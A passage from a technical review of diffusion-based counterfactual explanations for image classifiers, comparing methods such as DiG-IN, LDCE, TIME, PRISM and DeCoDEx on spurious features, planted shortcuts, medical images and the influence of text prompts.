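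| Steel arch bridge | Stone arch bridges | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | 0.94, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| Space bar | A bar in outer space | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The search returned many images that confirmed the errors with bridges and spoons, but only a few that fitted the "space bar" pattern. ConvNeXt-B also misclassified some real photographs of waffles, probably because ImageNet's photographs of waffle irons often include waffles. Augustin and colleagues don't give error rates for the LAION images. Such rates would be hard to interpret, because the search tool uses CLIP embeddings and so favours images that CLIP associates with the query.

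ImageNet's validation photographs provide a better check of the bridge error, because nobody selected them to show it. ImageNet has a separate class, "viaduct", that includes stone arch bridges. CLIP misclassified seven of the 50 validation photographs in that class (14 per cent) as steel arch bridges, though seven is a small number.

Augustin and colleagues then made counterfactuals of misclassified bridges, with "viaduct" as the target class. The edits changed the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes partly by geometry. This refines the first hypothesis, that CLIP ignores the word "steel". But this explanation is based on two published examples, and the researchers did not test it on real bridges with different arches.

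The errors seem to come from CLIP rather than from the model it was compared with. When the researchers replaced ConvNeXt-B with ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the search found the same four patterns.

Searches for images that ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B classify differently found subtler differences. ConvNeXt-B classified empty wine glasses as goblets, while ViT-B classified them as red wine. Only ConvNeXt-B recognised colourful shower curtains, and only ViT-B recognised grey ones. Only ViT-B classified a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes as "tabby cat". The published results include only a few generated images for each class and no check on real photographs, so these differences remain hypotheses.

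Counterfactuals can also help find wrong labels. Augustin and colleagues edited photographs that EVA02-L, a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, had apparently misclassified. They concluded that most of its errors come from photographs with several objects or from wrong labels, so its true accuracy is probably higher. They illustrated this with nine images but did not give a count.

### Do these neurons respond to the background?

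DiG-IN can also test what individual neurons in a classifier respond to. In *Salient ImageNet* (2022), Singla and Feizi examined neurons in the last layer before a ResNet-50's class scores and labelled some as spurious because these seemed to respond to the background. Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to edit photographs so as to increase or decrease the activation of such neurons while preserving the object.

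For fiddler crabs, strengthening one neuron added sand and weakening it removed the sand. For prairie chickens, another neuron did the same with dry grass. The table gives the range of the classifier's confidence in the correct class over the six photographs they show for each neuron:

| Class | Neuron weakened | Original photograph | Neuron strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab | 0.00–0.34 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 |
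| Prairie chicken | 0.00–0.64 | 0.57–0.99 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Gondola | 0.48–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Bee | 0.02–0.76 | 0.46–0.91 | 0.22–0.84 |

All four neurons had the same label, but their effects differed greatly. The crab neuron had a large effect in every photograph, while the gondola neuron made almost no difference in most of them. Strengthening the bee neuron lowered the confidence in "bee" in five of the six photographs, so more of the feature does not always raise the confidence in the class.

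Some of this effect is built into the test. The last layer computes the score for class $y$ as a weighted sum of the neurons,

$$s_y=b_y+\sum_n w_{y,n}\,\phi_n(x),$$

where $\phi_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$. If the weight $w_{y,n}$ is positive, weakening the neuron lowers the score unless other neurons compensate. The fall in confidence therefore does not by itself show that sand is the cause. What the edit adds is a realistic picture of the change that weakens the neuron. Photographs of real crabs on other surfaces would provide an independent check.

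Realism matters when an image is changed to strengthen a neuron. Singla and Feizi had used an attack that changed the pixels directly. In one fiddler crab example, the attack reached an activation of 9.8, compared with 5.7 for DiG-IN, but it produced mostly artificial patterns. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" was 0.00 for the attacked image and 0.99 for DiG-IN's.

A stricter question is whether the background alone can produce the class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for such cases using weighted combinations of neurons. DiG-IN edited photographs of other subjects to strengthen two of these combinations. Strengthening the first changed the surface of the water, which raised the confidence in "great white shark" from 0.02 to 0.29 for a fireboat and from 0.09 to 0.41 for an alligator. Strengthening the second, which responds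 to jets of water, raised the confidence in "fireboat" from 0.00 to 0.97 for a grey whale and from 0.22 to 0.99 for a pirate ship.

The alligator and the fireboat remained visible, and no shark appeared. These edits are stronger evidence than the ones with crabs, because a classifier is clearly at fault if a feature can make it predict a class when the object is absent. However, these are only four chosen examples.

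### What would a saliency map have missed?

Several of these findings concern properties that a saliency map cannot show, most clearly texture. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that an adversarially robust vision transformer recognised and an ordinary one did not. The search turned images of cabbages, koalas and brown bears into smooth, cartoon-like versions with the same outlines. In the six images shown for these classes, the ordinary classifier's confidence fell from at least 0.95 to at most 0.06, while the robust classifier's rose.

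This agrees with earlier findings that robust classifiers rely more on shape. A saliency map might highlight the bear for both classifiers without showing that one relied on its fur and the other on its outline. It might also highlight a shower curtain or an arch without showing that the curtain's colour or the arch's shape mattered.

Saliency maps are also poorly suited to showing features that are absent. A map can mark the brown head of the young eagle, but the viewer has to work out that a white head would have changed the classification. Maps are also of little use when the whole scene matters, as in LDCE's edit of an alpine landscape into a coral reef, because they highlight most of the picture.

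A saliency map may be enough to find small, local features that a classifier relies on. *DocVCE* reports that adding or removing only an identification number sometimes changed the predicted type of a scanned document. Earlier researchers had already found this shortcut with saliency methods, but the counterfactuals showed directly that the number can change the prediction.

### Tests with a known answer

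The studies of eagles, glasses and bridges can't show how many faults the methods missed. One way to measure this is to plant a spurious feature in the training data and check whether a method finds it. Among the methods based on Stable Diffusion, *DEXTER* comes closest to such a test. It searches for words whose generated images activate a class, so it also has to turn a classifier's responses into a recognisable feature, although it doesn't edit photographs.

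One of its tests used Waterbirds, a dataset built so that most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Another used portraits from CelebA in which few blond people are men. DEXTER's words served to pick out the images in the neglected groups, and the researchers then retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Each cell gives the accuracy on the worst group, followed by the average accuracy:

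| Method | Hair colour | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7%, 94.9% | 62.6%, 97.3% |
| Retraining with the true groups | 90.0%, 93.3% | 89.9%, 91.5% |
| Retraining with words from captions | 90.4%, 93.2% | 90.7%, 92.1% |
| Retraining with DEXTER's words | 91.3%, 91.7% | 90.5%, 92.0% |

DEXTER's words worked about as well as knowing the true groups, so they must have captured much of the planted feature. But words taken from the captions of misclassified photographs worked equally well. DEXTER's advantage is that it finds its words without photographs, although the retraining still needs them.

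*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting classifiers trained on synthetic and real datasets with planted spurious features. To make the task hard, the study used little data and very few images that broke the spurious correlation, even in the validation set. The most consistently effective method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds counterfactual images to the training data.

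The other four methods need to know which images contain the planted feature. To avoid labelling these by hand, Delzer and Bender tried a technique that groups images with similar saliency maps, but it worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. This result favours counterfactuals over saliency maps for correcting a classifier, but it is not independent evidence because Bender also helped develop the winning method. The study measures how well the corrected classifier generalises, not whether a person could name the fault by looking at the counterfactuals.

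User studies could answer that question, but most of those for these methods tested something else. Participants in DiG-IN's study judged image quality, and those in DiffEx's study saw the name of the edited attribute next to the picture. The *DEXTER* team trained one age classifier on balanced data and another on data in which men were overrepresented in one age group and women in the other. A language model then wrote a report on each classifier's biases, based on captions of the generated images.

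People recruited online rated the reports for the biased classifier 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5 for the two age groups, and the reports for the unbiased classifier 3.89 and 3.88. The raters already knew about the biases in the data, so their ratings show that the reports seemed accurate and clear, but not that the reports would have helped anyone discover those biases.

A larger experiment with saliency maps, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), used a better measure. Its 1,150 participants saw five examples of a classifier's decisions and then had to predict its answers on seven new images. One of the classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves and had a planted bias. Participants who saw an uninformative saliency map during training predicted the classifier's answers less well than those who saw no explanation.

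The same could happen with counterfactuals, perhaps more easily, because a realistic edit is convincing even if the generator added a feature that the classifier doesn't use. The design would work well for counterfactuals too. Participants would see counterfactuals, saliency maps or plain photographs for a classifier with or without a planted flaw. They would then have to predict the classifier's outputs and name any flaw they think it has. Including classifiers without a flaw would also show how often a convincing image leads people to report a flaw that isn't there.

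## What happens on images the generator does not know well?

The comparisons so far used mostly portraits and everyday photographs. Stable Diffusion's training data contained many such images but far fewer X-rays and retinal scans. A mismatch between the training data and the images being edited can affect all three networks in a latent diffusion model: the autoencoder, the denoiser and the text encoder. A problem in any of them may lead viewers of the edited image to misjudge why the classifier's prediction changed.

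### Three places where the edit can go wrong

Stable Diffusion's latent holds only four numbers for each 8-by-8 block of pixels, so the decoder has to rebuild fine detail from patterns it learned in training. If a mammogram has a bright speck only a few pixels wide, the autoencoder may erase it before any editing begins. If the classifier relied on that speck, its prediction may then change, and the viewer will attribute the change to whatever edit is visible.

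The denoiser can replace unfamiliar content with familiar content. Adding noise destroys detail, and the denoiser replaces it with what usually appeared in similar surroundings in its training images. A rare flower may become a common one, even if neither the prompt nor the classifier's gradient favored that change. If the classifier responds to the replacement, the counterfactual mostly reflects the generator's unfamiliarity with the original content.

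The text encoder may lack the domain's terms. If an LDCE prompt contains a diagnosis the generator has not learned, the implicit classifier's direction is close to arbitrary. The consensus filter may then remove the part of the gradient that concerns the disease, and the user may wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use it. Ordinary words can fail too, as when DiG-IN's generator produced a person for "Clumber spaniel". Learned words, as in TIME, are still limited by what the denoiser can generate.

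### Reconstructing the image without an edit

A simple control can separate some of these effects. Let $p(x)$ be the target classifier's probability for the target class. First encode and decode the original without adding noise, which gives $x_A=D(E(x))$. Then run the whole method with the same random noise as in the real edit but without any steering towards the target class, which gives $x_B$. The total change in probability splits into three parts:

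$$p(x')-p(x)=\underbrace{p(x_A)-p(x)}_{\text{autoencoder}}+\underbrace{p(x_B)-p(x_A)}_{\text{denoiser}}+\underbrace{p(x')-p(x_B)}_{\text{steering}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a mammogram a 0.10 probability of being "benign". The probability rises to 0.45 after the autoencoder encodes and decodes the image, to 0.60 after the unsteered run, and to 0.90 for the finished counterfactual. The edited image might show a tumour with a smoother border, but the steering accounts for only 0.30 of the total change of 0.80. The autoencoder accounts for 0.35 because it removed a small speck from the image. These shares are only rough, because the steering may act differently on an image that is already damaged.

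The control cannot test the denoiser in a method with exact inversion. EDICT, which TIME uses, returns to the starting latent whatever the denoiser predicts, so $x_B$ equals $x_A$ even for a kind of image absent from the generator's training data. The denoiser's poor predictions for such images then show only once the prompt changes. The control also cannot detect a missing term, because the term affects only the steering. To check for a missing term, one can generate images from the class name alone and ask an expert whether they show that class.

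In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to chest X-rays, then tested how well it reconstructed them by inverting each image and regenerating it without an edit. Most details survived, and their own disease classifier's outputs hardly changed, but the model garbled the small text in the corners of the X-rays.

That result holds only for the classifier tested. Classifiers are known to use marks on X-rays as shortcuts, and a classifier that relied on the corner text could change its prediction when the text became illegible. The test therefore has to be repeated for every target classifier.

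### TIME on driving scenes

Jeanneret and colleagues tried TIME on BDD100k, a dataset of photographs taken from moving cars. The target classifier, a DenseNet-121, decides whether the car should stop or move forward. DiME and ACE, which use dataset-specific generators, serve as the comparison:

| Method | FID | sFID | S3 | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 7.9 | 11.4 | 0.946 | 0.24 | 90.5% |
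| ACE ℓ1 | 1.02 | 6.3 | 0.9970 | 0.75 | 99.9% |
| ACE ℓ2 | 1.56 | 6.5 | 0.9946 | 0.79 | 99.9% |
| TIME | 51.5 | 76.2 | 0.7651 | 0.15 | 81.8% |

TIME ranks last on every measure. Its low S3 is consistent with its images, in which it changes most of the scene. ACE benefits from pasting its edits into the original photograph, but DiME does not do this and still scores far better than TIME.

Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the result to the task, in which the decision to stop can depend on several things at once. They conclude that general-purpose counterfactual methods do not suit complex scenes, which need specific architectures, such as a generator that represents each object separately. They also find ACE too constrained here because it mainly makes small changes, such as recolouring the red lights.

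The TIME paper still describes its images as useful for debugging. In one example, the red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared as the classifier's answer changed from "stop" to "move". The earlier ACE paper had found the same features, which makes them more credible. Without that earlier finding, a viewer would have little reason to single out the lights and blur from the other changes.

Unfamiliar content is probably not the main cause. Street scenes are common in web photographs, and V-CECE edits the same kind of scene object by object with a closely related generator. TIME has no mask and describes a whole class of scenes with a few learned vectors. "Stop" covers red lights, parked cars and pedestrians in many arrangements, so changing the word does little to limit which parts of the image the denoiser alters.

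### LDCE's failures on everyday photographs

Schrodi and colleagues list four kinds of failure for LDCE-txt on ImageNet. Some images come out blurred, as when an elephant should become an armadillo. Some edits distort human bodies, as in one from an acoustic to an electric guitar, and others distort faces, as in one from a lobster to a crab. Edits can also fail when the target class is very different from the original, as when a birdhouse should become an umbrella. All four problems get worse when the photograph contains several objects, of the same or different classes.

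The distorted people are a particular problem for explanation because their distortion may have helped to flip the class. A classifier may well use the person holding a guitar as evidence for "guitar", but a viewer will probably dismiss the distortion as an artefact because the person is not part of the object that LDCE is supposed to change. Compression makes small faces vulnerable, since a face 32 pixels wide covers only 4 by 4 positions of the latent, or 64 numbers.

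Schrodi and colleagues suspect that the blur and distortions come mostly from the generator. For distant target classes, they suggest a stronger classifier gradient, a weaker distance term or a noisier starting point. The first two may take the result further from the original, and the third requires more denoising steps. An edit from a birdhouse to an umbrella may still have no good solution, because it has to remove almost everything that identifies the birdhouse.

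### How far is Stable Diffusion from a brain scan?

*Latent Drifting in Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Medical Image Synthesis* (Yeganeh, Farshad and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurements of mismatch. It compares an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several adapted versions on two small datasets, one of 3,269 brain MRI scans and one of 800 chest X-rays. The prompts for the brain scans described healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's disease.

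Besides FID, they measured whether the generated images carried the right medical information by training classifiers on them and testing those classifiers on real images. The score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Generator | Brain FID | Brain AUC | X-ray FID | X-ray AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
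| Untouched Stable Diffusion | 313.6 | 0.41 | 331 | 0.43 |
| Textual inversion | 120.6 | 0.60 | 171.8 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned denoiser | 92.1 | 0.70 | 112 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned denoiser with latent drifting | 49.7 | 0.72 | 84 | 0.75 |
| Real images | – | 0.87 | – | 0.88 |

A classifier trained on images from the unmodified model learned nothing useful about either kind of disease. LDCE-txt's consensus filter would have no reliable reference here. The FID values come from a few hundred images, which tends to inflate them, so they can be compared within a column but not with the scores for portraits.

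The result for textual inversion matters for using TIME on medical images. Learned words greatly improved both scores, but Yeganeh and colleagues found that the generated brains still had the wrong structure. They did not test TIME, which starts from a real scan and so has some structure to preserve. But wherever TIME changes the scan, it depends on the same frozen denoiser.

Latent drifting, their own contribution, adds a constant $\delta$ to the mean of every denoising step,

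$$p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(z_t,t)+\delta,\;\Sigma_\theta(z_t,t)\big),$$

and uses the same shift during fine-tuning. A search over possible values picks the $\delta$ that brings the generated images closest to the real ones. With a drift of 0.1, the background of the brain scans became consistently black, as it is in real scans, and the shape of the brain improved. One number thus corrected part of the denoiser's habit of producing something like a natural photograph.

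Yeganeh and colleagues also edited real scans with a fine-tuned model. When changing a scan from Alzheimer's disease to healthy, the model mainly shrank the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. In the other direction, it enlarged them and increased the loss of brain tissue. These changes are medically plausible, but they were guided by the diagnosis in the prompt, not by a target classifier. They show what the generator learned about the disease, which may differ from what a particular classifier uses.

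### PRISM: a generator adapted to chest X-rays

Kumar and colleagues had far more data. They used CheXpert, a public collection of over 200,000 chest X-rays with yes-or-no labels for 14 categories, including diseases and medical devices. Because Stable Diffusion needs captions, they turned the labels into sentences such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly". Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. They then trained the denoiser and kept the autoencoder and text encoder fixed.

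To edit an X-ray, PRISM adds noise to its latent and denoises it under a changed prompt, for instance one that omits the disease. It discards the edit if the cosine similarity between the change in the image's embedding and the change in the text's embedding is below 0.1. It uses a classifier only to check the result.

When removing medical devices, PRISM changed the pixels by 0.031 on average, compared with 0.091 for GANterfactual, an older method that trains a GAN with guidance from a classifier. PRISM also changed its classifier's output more, by 0.845 compared with 0.781. But the two methods used different classifiers and image resolutions, so only a large difference between their results would be informative.

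Retraining the classifier gives better evidence that the edits contain real medical information. After Kumar and colleagues added PRISM's images to the training data, their classifier's accuracy rose from 80 to 88 per cent for pleural effusion and from 87 to 90 per cent for cardiomegaly. They do not compare these gains with those from adding the same number of ordinary X-rays.

PRISM has a different purpose from a counterfactual explanation. Kumar and colleagues show a case in which a method guided by a biased classifier left the fluid in place and altered a medical device. They count this as a failure, and it is one for a doctor who wants to see the disease. But it is the right result for someone auditing the classifier, because the classifier had learned to associate the disease with the device. PRISM would remove the fluid whatever the classifier had learned.

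### DeCoDEx and the planted dot

*DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) raises the same issue with a classifier whose fault is known. It uses a diffusion model that works directly on pixels without a prompt, instead of a text-to-image model, so it avoids both the autoencoder's losses and the problem of missing terms. In one example, the edited X-ray kept the small text that PRISM tends to garble.

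The researchers placed a black dot in the centre of about 90 per cent of the X-rays with pleural effusion and a small minority of the healthy ones, then trained a classifier on them. The classifier learned to detect little besides the dot. On test images, it recognised 97 per cent of effusions with a dot and 2.2 per cent of those without. A second dataset used real devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, instead of the dot.

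DeCoDEx guides the generator much as DiME does, but adds a detector $D_s$ that recognises the dot or device:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_c\,L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_s\,L_{\text{det}}+\lambda_p\,L_{\text{perc}}$$

The first and last terms work as in DiME, and the second penalises a change in the detector's answer.

| Dataset | Guidance | Flip rate | Detector's answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | Classifier only | 89.8% | 25.8% |
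| Dot | Classifier and detector | 100% | 97.8% |
| Devices | Classifier only | 97% | 76.3% |
| Devices | Classifier and detector | 89% | 99% |

Without the detector, the edits added or removed the dot in about three quarters of the images, exposing the planted fault. This is a success as an audit, but Fathi and colleagues treat it as the baseline to improve on because they want images that show the disease.

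DeCoDEx's perfect flip rate with the detector casts doubt on its explanations, because the classifier correctly labelled only 8 per cent of real healthy X-rays that contained a dot. If DeCoDEx made a diseased lung look realistically healthy and left the dot alone, the classifier should still predict effusion most of the time. The edits probably also contain adversarial perturbations or changes to the dot too slight for the detector to pick up. A doctor who saw only the cleared lung would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on fluid.

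The images still helped repair the classifier. With 200 of them in the training data, its accuracy rose from 8 to 53 per cent on healthy X-rays with a dot, and from 2.2 to 12 per cent on X-rays showing effusions without a dot. With real devices instead of dots, the gains were only about one percentage point.

### Is fine-tuning worth it?

A cheaper way to adapt a generator is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction,

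$$W'=W+BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 768 by 768 entries and $r=4$, this means learning 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Schrodi and colleagues used LoRA to adapt LDCE-txt's generator to the CelebA HQ portraits:

| Measure | Smile, before and after | Age, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 13.3, 12.1 | 13.9, 12.8 |
| sFID | 25.5, 23.7 | 25.3, 24.4 |
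| Attributes changed (MNAC) | 2.57, 2.68 | 2.38, 2.29 |
| Correlation Difference | 2.01, 2.29 | 3.99, 4.26 |
| COUT | 0.605, 0.631 | 0.576, 0.572 |
| Flip rate | 93.0%, 93.4% | 98.2%, 97.9% |

Realism improved slightly on both tasks, but the Correlation Difference worsened and the other measures were mixed. The small gain in realism is unsurprising because Stable Diffusion already generates faces well. On brain scans, which it could barely generate beforehand, fine-tuning the denoiser cut the FID by more than two thirds.

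However, this kind of fine-tuning does not correct the autoencoder's errors. PRISM still lost the small text after training on CheXpert because its autoencoder was not retrained. Retraining the decoder might help, but it cannot recover detail that the encoder never stored.

Fine-tuning also removes much of the reason for choosing a pretrained model. A hospital that refuses to release its scans cannot supply them for fine-tuning either. A public collection such as CheXpert could be used instead if its images are similar enough, but anyone with that many X-rays can also train a dataset-specific generator, as *FiRe* did for its pacemaker task. Fine-tuning makes the most sense when several hundred or a few thousand images are available.

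The most serious drawback is that the generator also learns the correlations in the new data. When Kumar and colleagues used PRISM to remove cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), it also removed the pacemaker but left other devices in place. Removing pleural effusion did not remove the pacemaker. Doctors may treat cardiomegaly with pacemakers, so the two often appear together in the training images. In another example, removing the devices made the patient look more female.

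Suppose an auditor uses PRISM to find out whether a classifier recognises cardiomegaly by the size of the heart or by the pacemaker. The edit changes both, so the prediction would flip whichever one the classifier uses. Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning would be unlikely to make this mistake, because it has not learned enough about X-rays to link the two. Fine-tuning therefore replaces visible errors with realistic ones that are harder for the user to notice.

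LDCE's results on portraits do not show this effect. If the generator had absorbed the dataset's correlations, its Correlation Difference should have fallen, but fine-tuning with LoRA raised it. However, the changes are small, and Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned their generator much more lightly than Kumar and colleagues did.

### Editing without the right words, or without a generator

Some recent work on specialised images tries to avoid the missing vocabulary. A peer review reproduced in *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of reviews written with the help of language models, describes a method called DIFFusion. It is meant for fine distinctions that experts find hard to put into words, such as those between monarch and viceroy butterflies or between two theoretical models of black holes, known as MAD and SANE. DIFFusion inverts the image and shifts its CLIP embedding by the difference between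 the average embeddings of the two classes:

$$e'=e+\bar e_{\text{target}}-\bar e_{\text{source}}$$

Examples of each class can thus replace its name. According to the review, DIFFusion flipped more images than TIME across six domains, including retinas and faces, and 30 participants learned to tell the classes apart better with it than with still images. But the aim was to teach people the difference between two classes, and a given classifier may use a different one. The average also includes everything else that differs between the two sets of examples, such as the backgrounds in collectors' butterfly photographs.

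Other medical work from 2026 has stopped using text. *MedDiME* (2026) guides the edit with the classifier but works entirely in a latent space, so the reconstruction test is still necessary. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) returns to a GAN. It reports better image quality than earlier counterfactual methods on three medical datasets, at a quarter of a second per image.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) drops the generator and builds the edit from causal explanations of the classifier's decisions. This removes the risk that a generator will replace an unfamiliar structure with a familiar one. The paper argues that the most informative image for an audit need not be the most realistic one, as long as it is close to the original and the classifier accepts it as the target class. But adversarially perturbed images also meet these two conditions,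 so such a method needs another way to make sure that its edits mean something to a doctor.

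## Does the text prompt shape the explanation?

A text-to-image model learns which features usually go with the words for a subject, so its counterfactuals can mislead the viewer even when it generates that subject well. This language prior can add a feature that the classifier ignores, such as grey hair when the classifier uses only wrinkles, or hide a feature that the classifier uses. The likelihood of each error depends on where the text enters the method.

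### Where the words enter

| Method | Role of the text | Can it add a feature the classifier ignores? | Can it hide a feature the classifier uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE-txt | Filters the classifier's gradient | Only indirectly | Yes |
| TIME | Learned words steer the whole edit | Yes | Yes, if the words fail to capture it |
| UVCE | A class name produces the first edit and locates the object | Yes | Yes, mainly in the background |
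| DiffEx | Words list the changes to try | Yes, as a side effect of an edit | Yes, if the list omits it |

LDCE-txt's template for flowers and pets includes the kind of thing the class name refers to, but for ImageNet it is just "a photo of a" followed by the name, which can be ambiguous. ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey, but most web photographs with that caption probably show the toy. The filter would then compare the classifier's gradient with a direction towards the toy. Schrodi and colleagues expect that more carefully worded prompts could improve the explanations, but did not test any.

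In TIME, the name of the class matters much less, because the method learns its own word. That word can pick up features the classifier ignores. It can also miss a feature that few training images show, since such a feature hardly affects the training loss.

Stronger guidance can also increase the side effects of an edit. With 35 inversion steps, Jeanneret and colleagues found that raising the guidance strength from 3 to 5 increased the Correlation Difference from 2.63 to 3.54, meaning that changes in other attributes fitted the dataset's correlations less well. The Correlation Difference also rose with 30 steps, but with 25 steps it fell from 2.82 to 2.33, so stronger guidance seems to increase side effects only when the inversion is deep.

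In UVCE, the class names influence both what the generator draws first and which part of the photograph it may change freely.

For facial attributes, Augustin and colleagues gave the text a third role. They turned a CLIP model into a classifier by comparing the portrait with two captions, such as "a closeup portrait of a man smiling" and the same caption with "looking sad". If $u$ is the image embedding and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the embeddings of the source and target captions, all of length 1, the classifier's probability for the target is

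$$p(t\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,u\cdot v_t}}{e^{\,u\cdot v_t}+e^{\,u\cdot v_s}}.$$

The classifier and the generator used the same two captions, so rewording them would change both at once. Testing the effect of the prompt would require separate captions for the two models.

DiffEx searches only for attributes named in its list of keywords. Kazimi and colleagues describe this list as covering the full range of a domain's attributes, although it lacked some features that StylEx found. Augustin and colleagues object to searching with a fixed set of attributes, because such methods miss any fault outside the set. They add that finding a prompt that describes an unknown fault is as hard as finding the fault.

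### A classifier that looks at the barn

Suppose a classifier distinguishes Holstein cows, which are black and white, from Jersey cows, which are brown. In its training photographs, the Holsteins stood in front of a red barn and the Jerseys in front of a blue one, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the barn. A user wants to know what change to a photograph of a Holstein would make the classifier label it "Jersey". An accurate counterfactual would make the barn blue and leave the cow unchanged.

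LDCE-txt would use the prompt "a photo of a Jersey cow". The latent of a 256 by 256 photograph has 1,024 positions. Suppose the barn covers 700 of them and the cow covers the other 324. The classifier's gradient has length 1 and points towards blue at each barn position, and has length 0.2 and points towards brown at each cow position, because the classifier also responds slightly to the coat.

The generator has mostly seen Jersey cows in pastures, so at the barn positions its implicit classifier points towards grass. If that direction is more than 50 degrees away from blue, the consensus filter deletes all 700 barn vectors. Suppose that half of the vectors on the cow pass. The total length of the gradient before and after filtering is then

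$$\sqrt{700\cdot1^2+324\cdot0.2^2}\approx26.7,\qquad\sqrt{162\cdot0.2^2}\approx2.5.$$

LDCE rescales the filtered gradient to full strength, so each surviving vector is about ten times as large as it would have been without the filter. The edited image will probably show a brown cow in front of a red barn. If the class doesn't change, the user at least knows that the edit failed. But a strong enough change to the coat might flip the class, and the user would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises Jerseys mainly by their coats.

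The filter would remove less of the barn gradient if the generator had no particular association with the area around the cow. About 12 per cent of the barn positions would then pass by chance at each step. If different positions passed each time, each would pass about 23 times in 191 steps, and the blue could still build up. If web photographs usually showed Jerseys in front of blue barns, the filter would keep most of the barn gradient. LDCE is therefore better at exposing shortcuts that are common in web photographs than those peculiar to a single dataset, which are often the ones a developer needs to find.

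UVCE would start from a caption such as "an image of a Holstein cow standing in front of a red barn". Replacing "Holstein" with "Jersey" makes the cow brown before the classifier has any influence. The classifier's confidence stays low because the barn is still red. During optimisation, the classifier's gradient pushes the barn towards blue, but the loss penalises changes outside the cow. The barn may turn slightly blue, or the edit may fail. Either way, the brown coat will probably remain, since nothing in the loss requires the cow to keep its original colour.

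TIME would probably change the barn, because the photographs that the classifier labels "Jersey" show a blue one. It would also change the coat, so the user would see the real cause, the barn, alongside a feature that hardly affects the classification. DiffEx would rank "blue barn" highly if its list of attributes included it, but a list for cow breeds might include only coats, horns and ears.

### Can the filter only suppress features?

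The prompt influences the final image indirectly, by determining which small changes the denoiser can build on. Schrodi and colleagues defend their filter by arguing that it can suppress features but not add them, so that only the target classifier and the unconditional denoiser influence the edit. The filter itself cannot add features, but the unconditional denoiser can add them in response to what the filter lets through. Suppose a faint brown patch on the cow's head passes the filter. The most probable image containing such a patch may show a Jersey, so the denoiser may add the breed's dark muzzle, even though the classifier's gradient did not favor that change.

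The early steps probably matter most. Schrodi and colleagues found that LDCE's edits begin as rough blobs and shapes and gain fine textures later, so a change that passes the filter early can affect everything drawn after it. Running the denoiser without steering would not reveal this effect, because the denoiser adds the muzzle only after the steering has changed the head.

The other reply is that different random seeds can bring back suppressed features. The evidence is five edits, including a zebra turned into a hippopotamus and an alpine landscape turned into a coral reef, each run with five seeds. The starting noise affected which features LDCE added or removed.

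Whether more seeds help depends on why the filter suppressed the feature. If a feature survives in a share $q$ of independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q=0.3$, five runs reveal it 83 per cent of the time, compared with only 5 per cent with $q=0.01$. Trying more seeds therefore helps when suppression is largely due to chance. In the barn example, suppression is systematic because every run uses the same prompt and generator.

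A feature might recur across seeds because the prompt favours it each time, not because the classifier relies on it. Changing the prompt's wording would be a better test than changing the seed. The prompt "a photo of a Jersey cow in front of a blue barn" might allow the classifier's gradient to change the barn, but the user would have to suspect already that the classifier relies on it.

### What the prompt achieves alone

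DiG-IN provides some direct evidence of what the text contributes. Augustin and colleagues examined UVCE's images after the class-name swap but before any optimisation. They report that the classifier often had low confidence in the target class, since it had played no part in the edit, and that the swap changed more than necessary. They give the confidence before and after optimisation for six examples:

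| Edit | Name swap alone | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Walker hound to redbone | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Head cabbage to cauliflower | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Audi S6 to Volvo 240 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Polar bear to American black bear | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Polar bear to brown bear | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Welsh springer spaniel to Clumber spaniel | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The table contains cases chosen to illustrate problems, so it doesn't show how often each result occurs. For the hounds, the swap preserved the layout but not enough of the right features, and the optimisation supplied the missing ones. For the bears, the name alone produced most of the increase in confidence.

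Even when the classifier's confidence is low after the swap, some of the changes in the final image can come from the swap rather than the classifier. In the Volvo example, the swap greatly changed the structure of the picture. The optimisation raised the confidence to 0.99 but did not restore the original structure, because the mask exempted the car from the distance penalty. The optimisation did restore the structure when editing a polar bear into a brown bear, but not when editing it into a black bear.

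It would therefore help to show users the text-only edit next to the finished counterfactual. Features that appear only in the counterfactual must come from the optimisation, while features that appear in both images may have come from the text alone, even if the classifier also responds to them.

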